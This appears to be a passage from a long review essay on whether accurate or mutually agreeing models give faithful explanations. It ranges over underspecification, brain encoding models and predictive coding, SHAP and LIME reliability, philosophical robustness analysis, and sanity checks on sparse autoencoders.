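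$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% for the first disease and under 5% for the second. Both fit the early data equally well, and they give opposite accounts of why the disease spreads. D'Amour and colleagues simulated their data from the model itself, so the form of the model was exactly right and only its parameters were in doubt. In practice, epidemiologists settle the matter with outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

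The thermometer problem also appears in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that researchers group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 such selections and used each to predict pressure inside the eye. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their scores differed far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two sets of participants was only 0.135. Each model's variants were an arbitrary selection from the groups, so its accuracy on British participants did not show that those particular variants affect eye pressure.

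Large neural networks behave similarly. Two copies of an image classifier differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate. They disagreed on average on 16% of ordinary test images, and on 51% of images of objects in unusual positions and settings.

These tests compare predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about explanations. An experiment with the language model BERT gives more direct evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how far each version relied on gender stereotypes about professions by correlating its preferences with the actual share of women in each job. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. "The model relies on occupational stereotypes" would therefore describe some versions well and others much less well, even though their scores were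 nearly the same.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the asthma records, where a model has to learn the misleading pattern to be the most accurate, so every good model shares the fault. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may have the right structure, but we can't identify them from their scores.

Later brain research shows a similar ambiguity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. It compared versions of BERT, whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it, with the model's context-free input and with an older method that gives each word one fixed representation. The contextual versions did not consistently predict brain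 activity better, but they explained some variance that the fixed representations missed. Different BERT layers also predicted much the same brain areas well. A researcher who interpreted only a BERT layer might conclude that a brain region combines words in context, when fixed word representations would have predicted its activity about as well.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and encoding models built on them predict brain activity better than most earlier ones. From this, some researchers infer that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words, a version of the theory called predictive coding. This claim about how the brain computes goes further than a claim about which topics a voxel responds to.

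The evidence looked strong at first. Feghhi and colleagues recount an influential comparison of 43 models in which GPT2-XL fitted brain activity best and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to stories and found that adding representations of upcoming words to a language model improved its fit to brain activity.

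*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) compared 97 representations of language, taken from word lists, language models, grammar taggers and translation systems, with brain scans of five people. It confirmed that representations that are better at predicting the next word also fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.847. But the fit correlated just as strongly, at 0.864, with how well a representation could reconstruct the other 96, and at 0.780 with how well it could reconstruct the inner workings of an English-to-German translator. If the first correlation showed that the brain works by predicting the next word, the last would show that it processes English by translating it into German, yet none of the five people spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth suggest that all three correlations arise because a representation that captures many aspects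 of language will be useful for all of these tasks.

They say the mistake is reasoning in the wrong direction. If the brain encodes a certain feature, a model that also encodes it should fit the brain better, other things being equal. But finding a feature in the best-fitting models doesn't show that the brain encodes it too.

Antonello and Huth also tested a consequence of predictive coding inside GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain makes such predictions, those layers should explain some brain activity that the others miss. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing beyond what the ninth did. Defenders of predictive coding can reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than words, or that fMRI is too slow and coarse to detect the predictions. Antonello and Huth accept that either could be true, but ask defenders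 of the first reply to specify what observation would count against it.

More direct evidence came from brain activity just before a person hears a word. Other researchers had found that the word's representation predicts this activity up to two seconds in advance, and does so better if the word is easy to guess. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, reproduced both effects in three people who had listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields and is much faster than fMRI.

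Then they ran the same analysis on the audio recording instead of the brain responses. Both effects still appeared, even though a sound wave cannot anticipate anything. This happens because neighbouring words are related. "Holmes" is a good clue that the previous word was "Sherlock", so the representation of "Holmes" can predict the sound of "Sherlock" or the brain's response to it.

The researchers tried to remove such relationships in two ways. They dropped repeated word pairs, and separately subtracted from each word's representation whatever the previous word could predict, but the representations still predicted the earlier sounds after each correction. In a second dataset, which used computer-generated speech, neither the brain recordings nor the sound showed the advantage for guessable words, which also suggests that the effect comes from the speech.

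In a commentary on the study in *eLife*, Antonello describes it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, because a method that finds prediction in a sound wave cannot show that a brain predicts. Neither Antonello nor Schönmann and colleagues deny that the brain predicts, and other evidence, such as slower reading of unexpected words, suggests that it does. Schönmann and colleagues propose requiring a word's representation to predict earlier brain activity better than it predicts the earlier speech, a stricter test that their own data did not pass.

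Simple features may also explain much of the original fit. When Feghhi and colleagues kept the passages whole, the length and position of each sentence accounted for everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. With fixed word meanings added, these features accounted for most of what the trained model could predict. In the three-language study, Yang and colleagues found that brain fit across layers did not follow the same pattern as surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under the model. One would expect the two patterns to match if shared prediction explained the fit.

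*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a more sweeping but less persuasive negative result. Jia required language models to beat several controls, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time, and none of 146 combined comparisons passed. The test did detect a signal that Jia had planted and, in one dataset, the similarity between repeated brain recordings. However, predictions correlated positively with brain activity in only 35 of the 414 comparisons of predictive power to begin with. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that predict the brain well.

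By contrast, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) breaks a language model's activations into separate features and finds that the brain's responses depend on the model's main, general features rather than its idiosyncratic ones. The paper presents this as a deeper correspondence between model and brain than accuracy alone implies. The finding gives some support for shared representations, and it came from examining which features predict the responses.

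The dispute matters less for an explanation such as "food preparation", which describes the topics that raise a voxel's response, not how the brain recognises them. But related topics occur together, just as neighbouring words do.

### What poor prediction rules out

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the confusion to two different aims. Explanatory modelling tests a causal theory about concepts such as trust or poverty, which researchers can measure only imperfectly. Predictive modelling aims to forecast new values of the measurements themselves. The two aims treat error differently. A model's expected squared distance from the truth has two parts:

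$$\mathbb{E}[(g(x) - f(x))^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that would remain on average over many training samples, usually because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from having only one sample. Someone who wants an explanation mainly tries to reduce bias, while someone who wants predictions will accept more bias for a larger drop in variance.

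The wrong model can therefore predict better than the right one. Suppose two unrelated causes, each with variance 1, affect an outcome, and the second has a small effect $\beta_2$. Omitting the second cause adds $\beta_2^2$ to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating its effect from $n$ cases, which adds about $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 cases, the model that omits the second cause predicts better whenever the effect is below about 0.1. A faithful description of that model would leave out a real cause. Unlike the problem of identical thermometers, this one shrinks with more data, and with 10,000 cases the threshold falls to 0.01.

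Shmueli nevertheless wants scientists to predict more. Of 1,072 articles published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, only 52 made predictive claims with data, and only seven of those carried out proper predictive modelling or testing. Shmueli calls prediction a "reality check" on theories, because anyone can observe a failed prediction, while an explanatory model is hard to contradict and impossible to confirm. The best predictive model also sets a benchmark. If a theory predicts far less well, it leaves much about the phenomenon unexplained.

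The best reply to the examples above is that they give no reason to trust an explanation from an inaccurate model, even though they show that an accurate model can produce a wrong one. In simulations with known answers, predictive accuracy was likewise necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Bad predictions can be much stronger evidence against an explanation than good predictions are for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of correct explanations and 60% of wrong ones come from models that predict well. Learning that a model predicts well then multiplies the odds that its explanation is correct by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Learning that it predicts badly multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8.

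A poor prediction score is weaker evidence against an explanation when the data are noisy. If the noise is so great that the models behind half the correct explanations and 70% of the wrong ones appear to predict badly, a poor score multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by only 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7. A poor score is therefore a good reason to discard the explanation for a voxel with a clean, repeatable signal, but for a noisy voxel it is mostly a reason to collect more data.

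## How far agreement between models supports an explanation

Researchers cannot use a held-out score to choose between models that predict equally well, so they often train several and trust whatever the models have in common. How strongly this agreement supports an explanation depends on what the researchers vary between models, because an error can show up as disagreement only if that variation lets the error differ between them.

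| What varies | Errors that can show up as disagreement | Errors the models may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Noise and gaps in the data, limits of the architecture |
| Data sample, redrawn from the same records | Patterns that depend on a few cases | Bias in how somebody collected the records |
| Architecture | Habits of one kind of model | Noise and bias in the data |
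| Input features | Dependence on one way of describing the inputs | Noise and bias in the outcomes |

Redrawing the pneumonia records, for example, would have produced one model after another in which asthma looked protective.

It also matters whether researchers compare the models' predictions or their explanations. Whether models agree in their predictions is easier to measure, but such agreement does not guarantee that their explanations agree, as the example of the identical thermometers showed.

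### Same prediction, different attribution

Training a neural network usually involves chance in several places. The weights start at random values, the training cases arrive in random order, and many networks use dropout, which switches off random units at each step. To separate these sources, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 100 only in the order of the data, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes on five datasets, three of tabular measurements and two of images, and kept the networks whose accuracy came within a small tolerance of the best.

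Agreement was measured by counting how many top-ranked features the attributions shared for two networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more, and networks in which everything varied agreed about as little as those with different starting weights. Four attribution methods gave broadly the same result. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate and give the same answer to the same case, yet differ in which features appear to support it.

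Varying the starting weights also produced the most disagreement in predictions, which Apicella and colleagues measured as the share of test cases on which at least two of the accurate networks disagreed. Adding networks to a set can never lower this share. On the tabular datasets, however, varying the starting weights gave the widest spread of accuracy and so left fewer networks within the tolerance, yet those networks disagreed more than the larger sets did, so the number of good models found is a poor guide to how different they are.

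The contrast between the sources was weaker for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest this may be because the top 10% of a small colour image is about 307 values, which makes accidental overlap more likely. But two random selections of 10% would share 10% of their values on average, whatever the size of the image, so the number of values cannot explain a higher average overlap. Another possible reason is that the image networks had a different architecture from the others, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

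Agreement was lower still in *Rashomon in the Streets*, a study of real traffic. The researchers trained models to predict a car's action from the changing positions of the objects around it, and then to identify the object that prompted the action. They kept 100 boosted-tree models with scores within 2% of one another and 32 graph neural networks within 5% of the best, and used SHAP to rank more than 40 features for each model. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings are unrelated. Averaged over all scenes, $W$ was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. Some of these models had picked different objects, so their rankings explained different choices. Among models that picked the object human annotators had marked, $W$ was 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The trees' rankings agreed much more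 on which few features mattered most than on the full order.

These figures limit how accurate the rankings can be about the traffic. Suppose that each scene has one true ranking of the features. Write it as a list $g$ and the rankings from $m$ models as lists $f_1, \dots, f_m$, all rescaled to mean 0 and length 1, so that the correlation of two lists is their dot product. If $\bar f$ is the average of the models' lists, its length is exactly $\sqrt W$, and therefore

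$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}(f_i, g) = \bar f \cdot g \le \lVert \bar f \rVert = \sqrt{W}$$

On average, the tree models' rankings can have a correlation of at most 0.63 with the true rankings, and the networks' rankings at most 0.37, though each ranking might still describe its own model perfectly.

Feature rankings can also depend on the data sample. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) used 25 public datasets, some for prediction and some for finding groups. For the prediction tasks, they redrew the training data 100 times and ranked the features each time with 14 methods, including regression weights, tree-based importance and SHAP-style scores. The rankings changed considerably more than the predictions. One of the methods was a random forest with permutation importance, which measures how much the predictions worsen when a feature's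 values are shuffled. On one genetic dataset, its rankings had an overlap score above 0.9 between samples, while every other method scored below 0.3. Different methods also ranked the features differently on the same data, even when they all predicted well.

Gan and colleagues found no general association between a method's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. The two were significantly related within only two datasets, and in one of those the relationship came from neural networks that did poorly on both. Liu and Udell had found an association, but with training sets of different sizes. Gan and colleagues compared methods trained on equal amounts of data, so their result supports the suspicion that sample size accounted for much of the earlier association. Their result is not decisive, because most methods were about equally accurate on any given dataset, and such a small range could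 hide a real relationship.

They treat stability as necessary for a reliable ranking, but not as proof that the ranking is reliable. One of their own grouping results shows why. They compressed a set of breast-cancer records into a few dimensions and sorted the patients into groups. The groups scored zero against the known classes with every method they tried, but were still moderately consistent from sample to sample.

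### Simulated data with a known answer

Researchers can test whether agreement between models goes with correct explanations only on data for which they know the correct explanation. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues made such data for *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, revised 2026). They had already reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated a description of the model as evidence about the customers, firms or markets behind the data. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

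Wang and colleagues built 81 artificial datasets, one for every combination of four properties with three settings each. A dataset had 10, 20 or 30 features, up to ten squared terms, up to ten interactions between features, and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one chosen feature and another. A formula with random coefficients turned the features of 5,000 cases into yes-or-no outcomes, with very little noise. As a careful analyst would, they then tried several kinds of model on 80% of the data, tuned them, kept the best, and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

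The researchers scored the explanations in two ways. Direction alignment measures whether an explanation correctly shows if a feature raises or lowers the outcome. They changed one feature of one case, held the others fixed, and checked whether the feature's SHAP value moved the same way as the output of the true formula. For LIME, they used the sign of the feature's weight instead of the change in SHAP value. A score of 1 means the direction was always right, and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the explainer's ranking of features by importance in the model and its ranking for the true formula. Because the same method, SHAP or LIME, produces both rankings, a flaw in the method could distort both in the same way and go unnoticed. Strength alignment therefore mainly tests whether the model has learned the formula.

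Average alignment was high on both scores, and SHAP did better than LIME, but some datasets had much worse results. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, as did LIME's direction alignment. A strength alignment of 0.5 still means the ranking is partly correct, but a direction alignment of 0.5 is no better than chance. An analyst with real data would have no true formula for checking whether their dataset was one of these.

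To test the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained twelve more models per dataset, three in each of four accuracy bands from 70–75% to 85–90%. SHAP's direction alignment rose by 0.104 for each 0.05 increase in accuracy, or by roughly 0.3 from the bottom band to the top. This is direct evidence that explanations of more accurate models are more often right about the world, which Liu and Udell could not show. The setting was favourable, though, because the data had so little noise that accuracy was a good measure of how close a model was to the truth. Wang and colleagues also trained some of the weaker models on less data, so the effects of accuracy and sample size are again hard to separate.

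Models with similar accuracy could still rank the same feature very differently. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, all within 3% of one another in accuracy, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one dataset with 20 features, which they chose as an illustration, the same feature came 1st in one model and 11th in another. Across all datasets, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of 20, though it was much larger for some features.

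Correlation between features harmed the explanations more than the other properties did. In 27 of the 81 datasets, correlation was at its highest setting and one feature was an exact copy of another. But each dataset had only one correlated pair, which made the test mild in that respect, since real tables of customers or patients often have many.

### Agreement in explanations and agreement in predictions

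Wang and colleagues then asked whether an analyst could use the ten models to spot the bad cases. They compared every pair of the ten in two ways, by the share of cases to which both gave the same label and by the rank correlation between their orders of importance. They averaged each measure over the pairs and correlated it with the alignment scores:

| Explainer | Models agree in their | Correlation with correct direction | Correlation with correct ranking |
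|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

If good models rank the features alike, the ranking is more likely to be right, but whether they make the same predictions hardly matters. With 81 datasets, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.69 to 0.86 for the figure of 0.792 and −0.13 to 0.30 for 0.088.

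Neither kind of agreement was much help for direction, meaning whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. SHAP's two figures are too close to tell apart, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variance. This is a serious gap because direction is the main thing many readers want from an explanation.

Another result suggests why agreement in predictions was such a poor guide to rankings. The models' predictions agreed much less in datasets with more interactions and squared terms, while agreement in explanations hardly depended on these terms. So agreement in predictions mostly reflected how complicated the formula was, and the variables in a complicated formula can still have an obvious order of importance.

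An analyst who cannot tell which model to believe could average the attributions of all ten. In the study, this helped a little at best, and the accounts of where it helped are inconsistent. According to the main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment. According to the appendix, it significantly lowered SHAP's direction alignment and improved LIME's strength alignment instead. In both accounts, the tail of bad cases remained. Wang and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME can suggest hypotheses about the data but should not be used to confirm them.

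All these results are about attributions, which are numbers. The correlation between two rankings of 20 features can be calculated exactly, but a person or a language model has to judge how closely written explanations such as "food preparation" and "kitchens" agree. The figure of 0.792 therefore doesn't apply to written explanations, even if the reasoning behind it might.

### Why the brain study's stability score could still work

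The stability score in the fMRI study measures agreement in predictions. Wang and colleagues learned almost nothing about rankings from that kind of agreement, but in the fMRI study the score was the factor most closely related to whether a phrase worked in the scanner. The findings are compatible because the studies used predictions differently.

SASC generates its phrase directly from the word sequences with the highest predictions. If two encoding models ranked all word sequences in the same order, SASC would start from the same list for both and probably return similar phrases. Interventional SHAP also depends on outputs for unrealistic combinations of feature values, where two models that agree on every real case can differ.

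The stability score is also stricter than a count of matching labels, because it compares the size of every prediction. Two classifiers give the same label even if one puts the chance of "yes" at 51% and the other at 99%. Antonello and colleagues computed the score on short sequences, whereas the models were trained on whole stories, so agreement is some evidence that the models share more than their behaviour on familiar inputs.

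The measure of success also differed. Raising a voxel's response is more like getting a direction right than ranking 20 features. For direction, Wang and colleagues found that agreement between models' predictions was about as informative as agreement between their explanations, but neither was very informative.

SASC's phrase depends only on the sequences at the very top of a model's list, and two models can correlate highly over all sequences but have different ones at the top. If there are 50,000 sequences and the two models' predictions follow a joint normal distribution, the two top-50 lists would share about 22 sequences at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.6, the cut-off used in the prefrontal cortex search, they would share only about five. Different lists can still have the same theme, since "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake" are both about food. Running SASC on both encoding models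 for every voxel and comparing the phrases would test the explanation more directly than the correlation does.

Antonello and colleagues also varied only the language model, and with it the input features of the regression. They fitted both encoding models by the same method to the same person's scans from the same stories. A burst of scanner noise during a story about cooking would have pushed both models towards the same wrong answer.

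### Errors that models share

The cost of such shared errors is easy to calculate. Let $M$ models each estimate the same quantity, such as how much text about cooking raises a voxel's response. Suppose that each estimate has an error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

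With ten models and independent errors, the variance of the average is $0.1\sigma^2$, so averaging removes nine-tenths of the error variance. With $\rho = 0.8$, the variance is $0.82\sigma^2$, about what 1.2 independent models would give. Adding more models hardly helps, since the variance never falls below $0.8\sigma^2$. Correlated errors may partly explain why averaging did so little for Wang and colleagues, who trained all ten models on the same data.

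Shared errors also make the models look more trustworthy. The expected variance of the estimates around their own average is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so when $\rho = 0.8$ it is a fifth of what it would be for independent models. Someone who treated the ten models as independent would divide the observed variance of $0.2\sigma^2$ by ten and put the error variance of the average at $0.02\sigma^2$, when the true value is 41 times as large.

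The same thing happens when an explanation is a ranking or a list of scores. Suppose that each model's list has correlation $r$ with the true list $g$. After rescaling to variance 1,

$$f_i = r\,g + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the part of the list that has nothing to do with the truth. If those parts have correlation $c$ from one model to another, the agreement $A$ between two models is

$$A = r^2 + (1-r^2)\,c, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad r^2 = \frac{A-c}{1-c}$$

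An analyst who finds that the models agree at 0.81 can work out their accuracy only by assuming a value for $c$:

| Correlation between the models' errors ($c$) | Correlation with the truth when $A = 0.81$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.81 | 0 |

In the last row, the models' agreement comes entirely from shared errors. Low agreement is easier to interpret because $r$ cannot exceed $\sqrt A$ as long as the errors are not negatively correlated. For example, models that agree at only 0.25 cannot correlate with the truth at more than 0.5.

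In the formula, $A$ equals $r^2$ when errors are independent, so agreement rises and falls with accuracy. The strong correlation of 0.792 in the simulations suggests that the models' mistakes about importance were largely independent, or at least that the shared part did not vary much between datasets. That is plausible for artificial data with little noise and no bias in its collection. Real records can cause every model to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the correlation.

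Researchers can reduce $c$ by varying whatever they suspect causes the shared error. In the brain study, they could fit the LLaMA model to half the scanning sessions and the OPT model to the other half, so that the two don't learn from the same scanner noise. Having less data for each model would itself lower the score, so a fair comparison would need a baseline in which both models used the same half. A shared error would still remain if cooking and family life occur together in both sets of stories.

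### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether we can infer that a result is true from agreement between models. The debate starts from a method that the population biologist Richard Levins defended in 1966. Every tractable model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a biologist cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem, relatively free of the details of any one model. Schupbach quotes his summary: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Houkes and Vaesen trace the idea to both Levins and William Wimsatt (1981), and take its core to be the search for results that various models share.

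Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. Bycroft (2010) reports in *Going Outside the Model* that they concluded the idea of robustness lacked a proper definition. They also objected that it amounts to confirmation without observation and works only in unusual circumstances. One such circumstance is when at least one of the models is true, because whatever they all imply must then be true. It is much less obvious why their common result should be true if every model is false.

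Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, responded with a new account of the practice, in which a robust theorem can be partly confirmed without a direct test. The theorem links a structure the models share to a result, and scientists may already have good reason to trust the kind of mathematics that expresses the link.

Machine-learning models have one advantage over Levins's, which is that each has been tested on held-out data. The objection still applies to their agreement, because a tenth network trained on the same records adds no new observations of patients or voxels. It is useful for checking whether the first nine results depended on an accident of training, but it can't supply information missing from the records.

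Climate models are a closer comparison, since scientists check them against past observations and then rely on what they agree about. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined whether agreement on an interesting hypothesis about future climate change makes the hypothesis likely to be true, or should at least raise scientists' confidence in it significantly. Parker found that the arguments for either conclusion fail for present-day models. The models might agree because they share an error. Other evidence may still support the hypotheses.

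Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement between models is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another, and that in much current climate research they do not. Explanations in words often have the same problem. "Birthdays" and "social gatherings" can both be true of one voxel, so two encoding models that both lead to "birthdays" give no reason to reject "social gatherings".

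### What partial independence is worth

Much of the later debate is about how independent the models have to be. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness analysis in 2010, and in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012) they answered critics who thought models are rarely independent enough for it. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argued that the probabilistic independence their argument needs is unattainable, and that a weaker version also fails in most cases, if not all.

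A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that the original condition is not credible. It argues that agreement can still raise confidence in a result by some amount even when the models are not independent, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.

A simple calculation supports both halves of the reply. Suppose that if an explanation is right, a second model leads to the same one 90% of the time. If it is wrong, there is a probability $s$ that the mistake has a shared cause, in which case the second model repeats it. Otherwise the second model matches it by chance 10% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by

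$$\frac{0.9}{s + 0.1(1-s)}$$

The factor is 9 with no shared causes, about 1.6 with $s = 0.5$, and about 1.1 with $s = 0.8$. Most of the support disappears long before the models are fully dependent, though some remains.

Adding models cannot make up for this. However many there are, they all agree with probability at most 1 if the explanation is right and at least $s$ if it is wrong, so

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all agree} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{all agree} \mid \text{wrong})} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

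If half of all wrong explanations come from a cause that affects every model, agreement among even a thousand models can at most double the odds that an explanation is right. It could raise an even chance of being right to two in three at most.

$s$ depends on what the models have in common, so a different kind of evidence can support an explanation more than many further models would. For "food preparation", a third encoding model fitted to the same scans would add little. The experiments in which pictures of food activated the same area used different people and no stories, so they are unlikely to share an error caused by the wording of the stories or by noise in one person's scans.

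## Whether better models get more faithful descriptions

Many researchers explain a model to understand the model itself, not a voxel or market that it predicts, so only descriptive accuracy matters to them. Better performance could make descriptions more faithful if training replaces accidents with regular patterns that a phrase can capture, or less faithful if the extra performance comes from many small exceptions that no short description covers. The most extreme test is a language model that has learned nothing, because its descriptions should be the least faithful if faithfulness improves with performance.

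### Descriptions of a language model with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test with sparse autoencoders. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the activity of one layer as a combination of separate parts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes

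$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's list of activations and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but $\sigma$ sets almost all of its entries to zero. In the main experiments, $z$ had 64 times as many entries as $h$, with only 32 active at a time. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature, meaning a pattern inside the model rather than an input such as age or income. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when active.

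There are too many features to describe by hand, so a language model writes each description from passages that activate the feature, much as in SASC. A test called fuzzing then scores the description. A language model gets passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

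Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on several layers of each model and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the descriptions. They then did the same for altered versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | All weights, as they stood before training began |
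| Re-randomised | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that represent each token at the input and output |
| Control | The input for each token, which is fresh noise at every occurrence; the weights are the trained ones |

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse relative to the trained ones. Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. A random network doesn't learn more by being larger, so better learning cannot explain the rise in the randomised versions. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to describe.

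The result refutes the common inference that a high average score means the autoencoder has found something the model learned to compute, but it does not show that the descriptions are false. In an untrained model, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its description was about that word. The description was reasonably faithful even though the network can't predict anything, so descriptive accuracy doesn't require predictive power. Other descriptions were poor. In a re-randomised model, a feature that responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" got a description about people or entities with authority.

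Random networks can have describable features because the text they process already has structure. Suppose an input is a sparse mixture $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has few active entries, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

which is a mixture of the same few entries in new directions. An autoencoder could therefore recover from a random layer what was in the input, above all which token is present. The control fits this account, because it removes the link between a token and its input, and the scores collapse. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even increase it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

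Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores don't show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few, and descriptions got worse as the spread increased. In the trained model, the spread grew with depth, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Those features are much better evidence of learned meaning than the average score. The experiment covers one family of models and mostly one explainer, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

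### Autoencoders with random parts

The autoencoder is also a trained model, and its performance is how well it reconstructs the layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model's trained weights and makes part of the autoencoder random instead. One version fixes the features' directions at random values, another lets them move only slightly from a random start, and a third fixes the weights that determine when each feature is active. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones in description quality (0.87 against 0.90) and reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). The description scores come from a single run, so the small gap between them is uncertain.

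Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most frequently active ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were active equally often, the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered only three directions but still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the activations well without finding most of the directions used to build them.

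Some measures do detect randomness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features of the image model CLIP with concepts that people labelled in two sets of pictures. The match got clearly worse when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoder, but a score for how far each feature responds to a single concept hardly changed. Measuring the match requires labelled concepts, so it cannot be used to evaluate a feature whose concept nobody has thought to label.

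### Features that recur after retraining

Retraining the autoencoder with another random seed is a more widely available check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

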